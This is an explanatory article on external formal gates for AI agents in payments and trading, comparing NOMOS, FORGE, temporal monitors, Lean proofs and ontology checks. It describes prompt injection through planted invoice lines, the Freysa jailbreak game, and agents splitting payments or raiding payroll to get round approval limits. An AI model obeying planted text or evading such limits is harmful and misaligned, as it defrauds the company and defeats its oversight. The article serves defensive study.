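# Whether External Formal Constraints Reliably Prevent AI Agents from Taking Unsafe Actions in Financial Systems

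## What is an external constraint on a financial agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are software functions that open a file, query a database or send a payment. Companies can connect agents to accounting systems, bank interfaces and trading platforms, where a mistaken action costs money and may be hard to reverse. An external constraint is a check outside the model. Each time the agent proposes an action, a separate program, called a gate, compares it with a set of written rules, called a policy, and either allows or blocks it. "Policy" can also mean the document the rules were derived from, such as a company's payment procedures. Some gates also use an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain, how they relate and what conditions they must meet. For example, an ontology might specify that every invoice has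 one issuer and every payee has a verified account. The constraint is formal in that a computer can evaluate it mechanically. A strict gate may require a proof that the action satisfies the rules.

### One payment from request to tool call

A company might let an agent read supplier invoices and pay them from the company's current account. Someone in the accounts department types "Pay the October invoice from Hallam Paper." The model receives this message, a system prompt containing the company's standing instructions, and a description of the tools it may use. It first outputs a request for the invoice file, and the surrounding software opens the file and adds the text to the model's next input. The invoice gives an amount of £4,200, an account number and a due date.

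The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names the payment function and specifies the payee's account, the amount, the date and a reference. The model has only written text at this point, and no money moves until ordinary software passes the request to the bank. A gate operates between these two steps.

The payment can go wrong in at least four ways. First, the agent may get an argument wrong. For example, the model may read £4,200 as £42,000 on a poorly scanned invoice, or make up a plausible account number when the invoice doesn't include one. The tool call is still well formed, so its format doesn't reveal the error.

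The agent may also misunderstand the instruction. "The October invoice" could mean the one dated October or the one due in October, and the agent may choose an invoice that a colleague paid last week. The payment is then wrong even though every argument matches a real document.

An outsider may also steer the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. A line at the foot of the invoice might claim that Hallam Paper has changed banks and give the attacker's account. AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with planted instructions, includes a set of banking tasks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, ran those tasks on an undefended open-weight model of 26 billion parameters. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is achieved, was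 46.5%. That figure comes from one fairly small model and one attack template, so it is a poor guide to what a frontier model would do, but it shows that the threat is more than hypothetical.

Finally, even when no attacker is involved and the agent has misread nothing, it may choose a harmful step because that step serves its task. An agent told to clear every overdue invoice by Friday might draw on the payroll account if the current account holds too little. If payments above £5,000 need a manager's approval, it might split a £9,800 invoice into two payments of £4,900.

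*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may misunderstand its task, follow planted text or attempt arbitrary actions. Its enforcement system, FORGE, needs no model of why the agent proposed an action. A £42,000 payment exceeds a gate's £5,000 limit whether it resulted from a bad scan or an attack. An invoice split into payments of £4,900 is harder to catch, because each payment is under the limit. To catch it, the gate needs a rule about the running total and a record of earlier payments.

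### Prompt rules, judges and gates

Suppose a company wants its agent to pay only accounts on an approved-supplier list. The easiest way is to write the rule into the system prompt. Palumbo and colleagues call such defences best-effort, because nothing guarantees that the model will comply.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, gave agents written policies in the system prompt and counted the runs that broke at least one requirement that software could have enforced. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, GPT-4o broke at least one such requirement in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%, with another 10% of GPT-5's runs impossible to classify. Across all their settings without enforcement, the share ranged from 20% to 78%. The highest share came from a medical-records agent that had generic web-request tools and users who were trying to manipulate it.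 None of these tasks involved a payments department, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that newer models would do better still, but if a company's agent makes thousands of payments, even a much lower rate would produce violations regularly.

A public game from November 2024 shows the weakness. Its makers gave an agent named Freysa control of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it that it would fail if it decided to send the money, "regardless of anything that is said". Players paid a fee for each message trying to persuade it to send the money. The fee started at $10 and rose with every attempt, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players had made 482 attempts by the time one of them won $47,316.05. The agent had a working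 transfer function, and only an instruction to the model prohibited its use. A gate that blocked all outgoing transfers would have made the game unwinnable.

Freysa is limited evidence because it was a contest that invited attack, on a model that is now old. Seth Geftic of the security company Huntress argued in PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say* that production systems in finance have safeguards that would have blocked the attempt. He may well be right, but that is an argument for having safeguards beyond the instruction. The same pattern applies to payments, where hundreds of refusals don't help once a single attempt succeeds.

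A company can instead have another model, called an LLM judge, read the proposed payment, and often the conversation behind it, and assess whether the payment is acceptable. Unlike fixed rules, a judge can handle questions that nobody knows how to write as code, such as whether an invoice plausibly describes goods that the company ordered. Hong and colleagues accept that some requirements need a judge for this reason. But a judge can err, and if it reads the invoice, it also reads anything an attacker has planted there. It also takes time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a published system that has a model verify each state-changing action, the system made 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations and lengthened the average simulation by 74%.

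A gate here decides by applying fixed rules to recorded facts. For the Hallam Paper payment, it checks whether the account number in the tool call is on the approved list and returns an error to the agent if it is not. The same call with the same facts always produces the same decision. Text in the invoice may influence the model, but it cannot change this check.

In the tests by Hong and colleagues, violations fell to 0% once such checks were in force. As the researchers point out, this result follows from the design, because they counted as violations exactly those calls that their checks reject. The tests show that software can enforce a rule of this kind every time, but they don't show whether the rules were the right ones.

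In practice, the line between judge and gate is not always clear. FORGE lets policy writers use a classifier as an input to a policy, and Yu and colleagues use a language model to extract rules from a policy document before any agent runs. Hong and colleagues class systems that depend on model-written rules as probabilistic because the model may write a bad rule. That label seems right for the whole pipeline but not for the gate. Once the rules are fixed, the gate enforces them as predictably as if a person had written them, although the rules themselves may be wrong.

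### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out the theory of such checks in the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was a human user. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those people could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the problem of the "malicious user", who already has legitimate access and misuses it. A payment agent is in much the same position, because the company has deliberately given it the payment tool.

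The proposed answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and the permitted operations in each cell. Anderson's panel attached three requirements to any implementation:

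- Nobody can tamper with it. An agent that can edit the approved-supplier list has in effect defeated the gate that reads the list.
- It always runs. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

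The panel showed how an existing system, a Honeywell machine of the time, failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and the operating system mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to examine completely.

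The panel was also sceptical of testing by attack, because it can reveal flaws but cannot show that a system is secure. Likewise, a gate with an attack success rate of zero on a benchmark may still be vulnerable to attacks that the benchmark did not include.

The requirement that the check always runs is called complete mediation, a name Saltzer and Schroeder gave it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For a payment agent, this means that every action must pass the check and that the agent must have no other way to achieve the same effect. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and said it requires a foolproof way to identify who made each request.

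They also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. For example, a company can keep a list of approved payee accounts and block payments to all others. This stops a payment to a fraudster's new account, which a list of forbidden accounts would allow because nobody has listed it yet. Omissions from an approved list are also easier to notice, because a missing supplier will soon complain about an unpaid invoice, while a gap in a list of forbidden accounts can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

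### What the guarantee rests on

A gate offers a conditional guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy faithfully represents the intended behaviour, that the facts supplied to it are accurate, and that the system intercepts actions before they take effect. Splitting the first assumption into the policy's scope and its wording gives four conditions.

1. *The rules cover the harm.* An unsafe action that no enforced rule forbids is a coverage gap, and the gate lets it through. Yu and colleagues built a gate that stopped every AgentDojo payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attack runs, however, the agent diverted an injected payment to a payee already in the account's history, and the policy allowed that.

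2. *The rules express what their authors meant.* "Payments above £5,000 need approval" might refer to each payment or to a day's total for one supplier, and the code has to pick one. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who must translate their protection needs into a radically different specification language will make errors.

3. *The facts are true and current.* If a fraudster has already talked a clerk into changing Hallam Paper's account number in the supplier list, the gate will approve the fraudulent payment, and by its rules it will be correct. Many rules also depend on provenance, the record of where a value such as an account number came from, and that record can be wrong too. Saltzer and Schroeder urged scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed.

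4. *Every action passes the gate.* If the agent can also log in to the bank's website through a browser, a check on the payment tool protects very little.

If any one of these fails, a bad payment can get through. A formal proof does not remove this dependence, because it shows only that an action satisfies the rules as written, given the facts supplied.

### The price of refusing

A gate that blocked every payment would meet all four conditions but be useless. Assessing a gate's reliability therefore requires counting the legitimate work it stops as well as the harm. One common measure of the legitimate work stopped is the benign firing rate, the share of legitimate runs in which a rule would have blocked or flagged something.

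An AgentDojo task very similar to the Hallam Paper payment shows the conflict. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the biller's account number appears only in that file. The attacker plants another account number in the same file. The gate that Yu and colleagues built allows payments only to parties whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. It therefore refuses both the attacker's payment and the genuine one, and the bill stays unpaid until a person confirms the biller's account some other way.

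Hong and colleagues found that agents completed at least as many tasks with their checks in force as without them. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 36% to 48%, although with 50 tasks that rise could be chance. They attribute the result to error messages that state which requirement a blocked agent broke, so it can try a permitted alternative. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding because the tasks differ. An airline agent that may not cancel a flown flight can usually do something else for the customer. Yu and colleagues trace almost all of their drop in completed tasks to those in which the agent must act on a target it discovered by reading, and paying a new supplier's first invoice is a task of this kind.

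## How does a gate decide whether a payment or trade may proceed?

Gates differ in the language their rules are written in and in where they get their facts. Two versions of the Hallam Paper payment show these differences. In the honest version, the October invoice gives the same account number the company used when it last paid Hallam Paper. In the fraudulent version, an attacker has added a line to the invoice with a new account number. The user types the same instruction in both versions, and the two tool calls differ only in the payee's account.

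### Rules stored as data

NOMOS, the gate that Yu and colleagues built, stores each rule as a record with five fields: an identifier, a type, the tools the rule guards, a condition, and the policy sentence the rule came from. The condition must come from a fixed list of named tests, which a person prepares once for each domain. Before deployment, a language model matches the policy's sentences to these tests and tools. At run time, ordinary code evaluates the tests within microseconds.

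Three rules cover the AgentDojo banking tasks. The first forbids setting a password that came from anyone but the account holder. The second forbids sending money to a recipient whom the account holder hasn't identified and who isn't in the transaction history. The third allows a payment or account change only if the account holder's own messages ask for one. This last rule is loose because a request for a different change also satisfies it.

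The gate keeps the facts in a store that it fills only from fields in real tool results and the user's own messages. Nothing the agent writes is added, so if the planted line contains a claim that the finance director has approved the new account, and the agent repeats it, the store still contains no approval.

In the honest version, the agent reads the invoice and lists the account's past transactions, which include last month's payment to Hallam Paper, so that account number enters the store. When the agent proposes the £4,200 payment, the gate checks the payment tool's two rules. The recipient is in the history and the user asked for a payment, so the call runs. In the fraudulent version, the new account number is in neither the history nor the user's message. The gate blocks the call and returns an error with the rule's name and its policy sentence, so the agent can go back to the user.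 None of the three rules checks the amount, so a misread £42,000 payment to Hallam Paper's usual account would pass.

### When a fact is missing

NOMOS has two types of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition is true. A rule author could often use either one when the facts are complete, but they behave differently when the store has no entry for the relevant fact.

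Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments above £5,000 and bans payments to suppliers under investigation for fraud. The gate treats any fact missing from its store as false. The approval rule is a precondition, which allows a payment only if its condition is true, so the gate blocks the payment when the store has no record of an approval. The fraud rule is a prohibition, which blocks a payment only if its condition is true, so the payment goes through without any warning when nobody has loaded the list of investigations. Yu and colleagues therefore made their compiler prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

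The banking rule about recipients is a prohibition, yet it blocks accounts that the store has never held, because its condition, "the recipient is unknown", is true when there is no record. So whoever writes a rule has to check the wording of the condition as well as the type of rule. Even this wording fails if the condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have. In the AgentDojo version of NOMOS, a prohibition then evaluates to false and the call passes. This happened with an email tool whose field was called "recipients" while the condition read "recipient". The compiler now checks for such mismatches.

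For the customer-service tasks, NOMOS also requires the user to confirm each write (an action that changes a record), and each confirmation works only once. If the user approves the Hallam Paper payment and the bank's system returns an error, the agent needs a new confirmation before it tries again. Yu and colleagues regard a retry as a new request for authority because an agent that retries on its own may end up making a call quite different from the one the user approved. This seems a sensible precaution for payments, since a timeout doesn't always mean that the payment failed. It is somewhat tedious for the user, because a yes to a list of three invoices covers only one of the payments.

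The banking rules do not require such confirmation. Each AgentDojo task gives the agent a single instruction, and the user has no later turn in which to confirm anything, so Yu and colleagues replaced the clause with the looser requirement that the user's messages ask for a change. An accounts department could restore the confirmation requirement because it has people to ask.

### Tracing what led to the payment

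The fact store in NOMOS can show that an account is known, but not how the agent arrived at it. FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, records that route as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point, with arrows to the later events it may have influenced. For the Hallam Paper payment, arrows lead from the user's message to the agent's request for the invoice file, then to the text of the invoice, and then to the proposed payment.

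Nobody can tell from outside which part of a model's input led to a given output, so FORGE treats each output as depending on every message in the history that the model received. It overstates influence on purpose, because a missing dependency would hide part of the history from the rules, while an extra one may cause an unnecessary block.

The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. Each rule has a conclusion on the left and, on the right, the conditions that must all hold for the conclusion to follow. Here is a payment policy modelled on the one that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo, with simpler names:

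```
Tainted(x) :- OutsideText(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Trusted(v) :- UserMessage(m), Contains(m, v).
Trusted(v) :- OnSupplierList(v).
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a), Payee(a, v), not Trusted(v).
```

The top line marks an event as tainted if it consists of text from outside the company. The line below passes the taint on to anything that depends on a tainted event. This rule refers to itself, so it follows a chain of any length, such as from an invoice to a summary to a second agent to a payment. An account number is trusted if it appears in the user's message or on the supplier list. The last line denies a tainted payment to an untrusted account.

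When the agent proposes the payment, FORGE holds the call until the rule engine has received every recorded event that led up to it. It then gathers facts about the call, the graph, and the verified identity of whoever the agent is working for, and derives everything that follows from them. The fraudulent payment is tainted because it depends on the invoice. The account it would pay is neither in the user's message nor on the supplier list, so the engine derives a denial and the payment never reaches the bank.

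The legitimate payment is also tainted, because the agent had to read the invoice to make it. The gate allows it because the account is on the supplier list. Palumbo and colleagues compared their policy with a stricter one that forbids any consequential action once untrusted text enters the agent's context. Under that policy, the agent could not pay a legitimate invoice after reading it.

A denial overrides everything else in FORGE. If the engine derives no denial and some rule expressly allows the call, the call runs. If no rule allows or denies it, the engine applies a default chosen by the company. Because Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, a type of payment that no rule mentions will go through unless the default is to deny. The last line of the policy compares the payee with the trusted accounts, so it produces no denial when the payee field is empty. Palumbo and colleagues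 fixed this by adding a rule that denies a tainted action whose destination field is empty.

The graph also lets a policy tie an approval to the work it was meant for. In a drug-safety system with five cooperating agents, Palumbo and colleagues required an approval given in the current session before an agent could query a government database. An accounts department could use a similar rule to stop a manager's approval for one supplier's invoice from covering a payment that another agent prepared in a different session.

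Datalog is less convenient for rules about time. FORGE's language has no built-in way to express "within the last 24 hours" or "no more than three payments an hour", so the policy's author must handle the timestamps by hand.

### Rules about time and history

Temporal logic has such expressions built in. Engineers have long used it for runtime verification, which means checking the events of a running system against a formal specification. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents. It states its rules in metric first-order temporal logic and uses an existing program, MonPoly, to check events against them. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to particular payees or invoices, and "metric" means that it can measure how much time has passed.

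Their rule for payments flags any transfer to a payee never seen before in the account data. The pattern that counts as a violation is:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ◆ means "at some time up to now". The formula means "money is going to p, and p has not been a known payee at any time up to now." The monitor reports a violation whenever this is true of any p. The agent may therefore send money to p only if p has been a known payee at some time up to now.

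Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the formula with a supplier invoice much like Hallam Paper's. The agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, it sends the money to the supplier's account, which the lookup returned among earlier payments. In the attacked run, it makes the same three calls in the same order but sends the money to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The formula is true only of the attacked run. A rule that covers only the last call can't compare the account with earlier payments.

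NOMOS performs nearly the same test when it checks a recipient against the transaction history. In NOMOS, a programmer has written the meaning of "known" into the code, whereas the temporal formula states explicitly that the payee must have appeared earlier, and a general-purpose engine evaluates it. Kekatos and colleagues accept that a rule engine with a memory could do the same job, but they favour the formula because people can read, audit and reuse it.

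Someone still has to define which records make a payee known. The simplest definition accepts any account number that follows the word "recipient" or "sender" in earlier messages, so an attacker can get an account accepted by planting a line that looks like a bank record. A stricter definition accepts a number only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent actually made.

Adding a time limit to a rule takes little extra notation. One test rule allows a data export only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made after 48 hours. A similar rule for payments would catch an agent that relies on last week's approval. Another test rule flags a device's third operation within six hours. A similar limit on payments to one supplier in a day would catch an agent that split the £9,800 invoice into two payments of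 £4,900, but it would also flag two genuine invoices that fell due on the same day.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote the logs for these timed examples themselves, because the recorded agent runs they studied contained no timestamps. MonPoly read the logs only after the runs had finished, so it blocked nothing. To use it as a gate, a company would need other software to hold each call until MonPoly had checked it. Otherwise, MonPoly would detect a fraudulent payment only after the money had left.

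The evaluation of the formulas looks dependable. Three monitors flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attack sequences: MonPoly, a second version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, and an independently built monitor. The step before it, sorting tool calls into categories, is weaker. A script did this by looking for words such as "transfer" or "invoice" in the tools' names, and its categories fully matched a person's labels for 47 of 54 tools. The script would produce no payment event for a payment tool called "settle_bill", so no formula about transfers could catch what the agent did with it.

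### Turning a trade into a theorem

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for trading firms, called the Lean-Agent Protocol. Under this protocol, a trade runs only after a computer has checked a proof that the trade obeys the firm's rules. The protocol uses Lean 4, a programming language for stating and proving mathematical claims. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step of the proof.

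Before any trading, a compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as "no trade may exceed 10% of the capital available that day." Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean code and repairs the code until it compiles. The firm then stores the compiled code as part of its fixed policy.

Later, an agent proposes to buy 50,000 Apple shares at the market price. Software called the orchestrator intercepts the call and adds current figures, such as the available capital. It then restates the proposal as a conjecture, a claim that still needs a proof. If the shares cost $200 each and the firm has $120 million available, the conjecture is that 50,000 × $200 is at most 10% of $120 million, that is, that $10 million is at most $12 million. This is true, so the kernel accepts a proof of it and the order goes to the market. If the firm had only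 $90 million, the limit would be $9 million, no valid proof would exist, and the order would not go through.

The gate would check the Hallam Paper payment the same way. The conjecture might be that the payee's account is on the supplier list and that the amount, £4,200, is at most £5,000. In the fraudulent version, the account isn't on the list, so the conjecture can't be proved and the gate blocks the payment.

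Rashie labels a blocked action "refuted", which is too strong. The kernel rejects any conjecture that lacks a valid proof, and the software can fail to find a proof of a true statement. The gate could therefore block a compliant trade, though that is safer than allowing a noncompliant one.

The paper claims that this design provides "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" at microsecond speed and makes firms "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". It reports no trial on trades, no count of bad orders stopped or good orders refused, and no timings of its own. The proposed rollout would begin with a "shadow" phase, in which the kernel checks logged actions after the fact and staff compare its results with human compliance reviews. One purpose of that phase is to find out how often Aristotle mistranslates a policy, so the error rate behind the claimed certainty is still unknown.

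The speed claim rests on a figure of 5 microseconds, which Rashie takes from Amazon's testing of Cedar, a language for writing access-control policies. Amazon's engineers measured how long their Lean model of Cedar took to evaluate a request, not how long it takes to construct and check a proof about a trade. The paper also says that the slow work of generating proofs happens in advance, but nobody can prove a claim about buying 50,000 Apple shares before the agent has proposed the trade. A firm could prove in advance that any trade passing a numerical test complies with the policy, and leave only the arithmetic for run time. That would probably be fast enough for simple limits, but the paper gives no measurement for policies with many interacting conditions.

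Its legal argument is also weak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep pre-trade controls that are "reasonably designed" and under their "direct and exclusive control". Rashie argues that a filter with any chance of error fails the test of exclusive control. But exclusive control concerns who runs the filter, and "reasonably designed" is a lower standard than certainty.

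### What the proof establishes

A checked proof establishes that the action satisfies the formal rule, given the inputs. In the Apple example, it shows that $10 million is at most 10% of $120 million. Planted text cannot change the kernel's arithmetic, and an auditor can check the proof again a year later.

The proof does not establish that those numbers are accurate for the firm. The orchestrator supplied the $120 million figure. If the firm lost money that morning and has only $80 million left, the true limit is $8 million, and the $10 million trade exceeds it even though the proof is still valid. The $200 price is also an estimate, since a market order trades at whatever price is available when it reaches the exchange.

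The formal rule may also be weaker than its author intended. If the Lean version applies the 10% limit to each trade separately, and the orchestrator keeps using the morning's capital figure, an agent can make ten trades of 9% each and commit 90% of that capital, with a valid proof for every trade. Compiling the rule does not reveal the problem, because a limit on each trade and a limit on the day's total are both valid Lean code.

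Rashie acknowledges the main point in passing, describing Aristotle's output as correct "relative to the formalized problem statement". The paper also warns that an attacker might get Aristotle to translate a forbidden action into a permitted symbol, in which case the kernel would approve the violation. This warning is right, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a firm would be impervious. It also leaves unclear whether Aristotle helps handle live trades. The main account gives that job to the orchestrator, but the paper also recommends stripping untrusted text before it reaches Aristotle, which would matter most if the model read live data.

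As a further defence, Rashie would run the checker and the agent's tools in a sandbox, which keeps code away from the rest of the computer. A sandbox can stop malicious code from reading the firm's files, but not a bad trade that the gate has approved, because approved trades have to leave the sandbox to reach the market.

For a single numerical limit, a proof adds little, because an ordinary line of code that compares the trade with the limit returns the same answer from the same inputs. Proofs are more useful for claims that cover too many cases to test. According to Rashie, Amazon used Lean to prove that in Cedar a rule forbidding access always overrides a rule permitting it, whatever the order of evaluation. Engineers could similarly prove, once, that a payment gate's code never approves a sequence of payments that takes the day's total above the limit. This would rule out the ten-trades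 problem for that gate, but only if the gate recorded every payment correctly.

### Choosing between the designs

Progent and VeriGuard divide the work between models and fixed checks in other ways. Yu and colleagues, whose own system competes with both, describe how the two systems work.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. For example, a rule might allow the payment tool only for certain recipients. A person can write the rules, or a language model can generate them from the user's request and update them as the task proceeds. Either way, the check itself is a fixed computation. Generated rules can fail when the request leaves out a detail they need. The request "Pay the October invoice from Hallam Paper" contains no account number, so a model working from it cannot determine which account is right, and the attacker's account may pass the check.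 Yu and colleagues traced most of the attacks that got past Progent in their banking tests to requests of this kind. A hand-written rule that lists the approved accounts would avoid this problem.

VeriGuard has a language model write the policy as Python code before deployment. A verification tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies a contract, which is a formal statement of what the code must do. If the code fails, the model revises it and the tool checks it again. This process can prove that a function rejects every account missing from its approved list. At run time, however, a language model decides which of the agent's data to pass to the function. If that model passes Hallam Paper's usual account while the actual tool call contains the attacker's, the function will approve a payment to the attacker.

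| Design | What its rules can refer to | What must be right, apart from the rule | Language model at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | A fixed list of tests on the call, tool results and user messages | The code for each test and the records it reads | No |
| FORGE | The chain of events behind a call, even across several agents | The event graph and any outside data the rules consult | Only if the policy includes a model-based classifier |
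| Temporal monitor | Particular payees, the order of events and elapsed time | The conversion of tool calls into events, and the timestamps | No |
| Lean-Agent Protocol | In principle, anything expressible in Lean | The figures the orchestrator supplies | Unclear for decisions; yes for explaining refusals |
| Progent | The tool and arguments of the current call | For generated rules, the model's reading of the request | Only if a model generates the rules |
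| VeriGuard | Conditions expressible in verified Python code | The contract and the data a model passes to the code | Yes, at each check |

Researchers tend to compare rival systems on the features their own system has, so published comparisons need some caution. Palumbo and colleagues credit only FORGE with tracking causes across several agents, and Yu and colleagues credit only NOMOS with using recorded behaviour to screen individual rules before deployment. Both statements may be accurate, but neither shows which gate a payments department should prefer.

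A richer rule language also makes policies harder to check. NOMOS draws its conditions and tools from short fixed lists, so a simple program can find many broken rules within milliseconds, but NOMOS can't express a rule about running totals until a person adds that test to the list. FORGE can express far more, but Palumbo and colleagues note that automatic analysis of fully recursive policies may be incomplete. Someone checking a Datalog policy for errors therefore has more to consider, with less help from software.

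This flexibility hardly matters when the rules are just an approved-supplier list and a limit on each payment. Given correct rules and the same facts, every design in the table would allow the legitimate Hallam Paper payment and block the fraudulent one, and so would a few lines of ordinary code. The richer languages are worth using when the decision depends on several events, as when an invoice is split, an approval has expired, or a payment has passed through several agents.

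## What does an ontology add to the gate?

An ontology describes things and how they relate, such as which companies are suppliers and who owns them. Most of the rule languages described so far deal instead with events, such as what the agent read before it proposed a payment. An ontology is useful when the reason to refuse a payment is a relationship that appears in neither the tool call nor the approved-supplier list.

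### Axioms and facts

An ontology has two parts. The TBox, short for "terminological box", contains general axioms that apply to every case. The ABox, or "assertional box", contains facts about particular companies and payments. A small ontology for the Hallam Paper invoice might look like this:

```
TBox
Every sanctioned party is a blocked party.
If a blocked party holds 50% or more of a company,
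    that company is a blocked party.
Every payment to a blocked party is a forbidden payment.
```

ABox
Hallam Paper is a supplier and an approved counterparty.
Corvane Holdings holds 70% of Hallam Paper.
Ostrel Trading holds 80% of Corvane Holdings.
Ostrel Trading is a sanctioned party.
Payment 118 pays Hallam Paper.
```

A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the two parts together. Ostrel is sanctioned, so it is blocked. Ostrel holds 80% of Corvane, so Corvane is blocked too. Corvane holds 70% of Hallam Paper, so Hallam Paper is also blocked, and Payment 118 is therefore forbidden. A gate with two flat lists would let the payment through, because Hallam Paper is on the approved list and its name isn't on the sanctions list.

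In description logic, the family of formal languages behind many ontologies, the ownership axiom is one line:

∃halfOwnedBy.BlockedParty ⊑ BlockedParty

The left side means "everything at least half owned by a blocked party", and ⊑ means "is included in". Since BlockedParty appears on both sides, the axiom applies again at each step of an ownership chain of any length.

This is the same pattern as the rule that spreads taint in FORGE, so a Datalog policy could follow the ownership chain just as well. The ontology mainly offers a set of shared definitions. For instance, once someone has classified a tool called "settle_bill" as a payment, every axiom about payments applies to it, so nobody has to rewrite the rules for that tool.

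Shared definitions can also spread a mistake. If the company adds an axiom that no approved counterparty is a blocked party, the facts about Hallam Paper contradict the TBox. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner could derive that any payment is forbidden, including the electricity bill. Such a gate needs to check for contradictions first and report them separately.

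The ownership axiom imitates the "50 percent rule" that the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) has long applied to companies that sanctioned people own. But the law firm Davis Polk describes enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over a US trust that OFAC treated as blocked because a sanctioned person could direct it, even though that person's stake was below 50%. An ontology with only the ownership axiom would have allowed payments to that trust. Adding an axiom about control is easy enough, but somebody still has to find out who controls the trust, which the people involved may be hiding.

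### Prompt text, tool filters and action checks

Companies use ontologies with agents in at least three ways, though product descriptions can make these uses sound alike. The software can put the ontology's text into the agent's prompt, use the ontology to choose which tools to offer the agent, or check each proposed action against the ontology.

*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes Foundation AgenticOS, a platform for company agents that does the first two. It loads the definitions for the agent's industry and role and adds them to the prompt as ordinary text, limited by default to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If the text is too long, the software keeps the material on roles first, then the industry, then how roles work together. Approval chains belong to the last group, so a long role description could push out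 the text about who must approve a payment. Even when the text fits, the model can fail to follow it, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 failed to follow written policies in the tests by Hong and colleagues.

The tool filter works outside the model. Each tool has a quality score, and the platform removes tools that score below the minimum for their industry. It then ranks the rest, partly by how closely their place in the industry hierarchy matches the task. A tool that serves both finance and healthcare must meet the stricter of the two minimums. Tuan and Sanyal call this requirement a "formal safety guarantee", but it covers only the tool's score. A filter can stop a report-writing agent from sending money, provided the software also refuses calls to tools it hasn't offered. But an accounts agent needs the payment tool, and the filter doesn't control which account the agent pays.

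Only a check on each action could stop the payment to Hallam Paper. Foundation AgenticOS can hold sensitive operations until a person authorises them, but it does not yet check the agent's output against the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal propose a validator for this, which would check whether a response uses defined terms, gives figures within the expected ranges, follows the prescribed handoffs between roles and cites the right regulations. Most of these checks concern what the agent writes, so a payment gate would have to check the payee and amount in the tool call against the ontology in the same way.

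### When the sanctions status is missing

Many ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which makes an open-world assumption, meaning that a reasoner treats a statement absent from the ontology as unknown rather than false. This suits combining data from many places, since no single source is complete. It can surprise people who expect an ontology to flag missing data, as a form with required fields does.

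Suppose the TBox contains the axiom "every payee has a sanctions screening result", and the ABox has no result for the payee Hallam Paper. An OWL reasoner reports no error. It infers that an unrecorded result exists, but it can't determine whether that result is "clear" or "sanctioned".

What happens to the payment depends on the question the gate asks. The validator that Tuan and Sanyal propose would use this test:

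valid(a, O) ⟺ O ⊭ ¬a

Here O is the ontology, a is the agent's output, and ⊭ means "does not entail". The output is valid as long as the ontology does not prove it wrong. If a payment gate used this test, a payment to someone with no recorded sanctions status would pass, because nothing in the ontology contradicts it. A safer gate would require proof that the payee is clear of sanctions and block the payment if the reasoner couldn't derive it.

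The Shapes Constraint Language, SHACL, checks data in a closed-world way. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft of the language's next version, counts a value only if the data contains a statement giving it. A "shape" lists the conditions that some group of things must meet. This one covers payees:

```
ex:PayeeShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Payee ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:screeningResult ;
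    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:in ( ex:Clear )
  ] .
```

The shape requires every payee to have at least one screening result, and every result to be "clear". Hallam Paper has no results, so the validator reports a violation and the gate can block the payment. Without the `minCount` line, the validator would look for results that aren't "clear", find none, and accept the payee.

| How the gate decides | Payee recorded as clear | Payee recorded as sanctioned | No status recorded |
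|---|---|---|---|
| OWL: block only if the reasoner proves the payee is sanctioned | Allow | Block | Allow |
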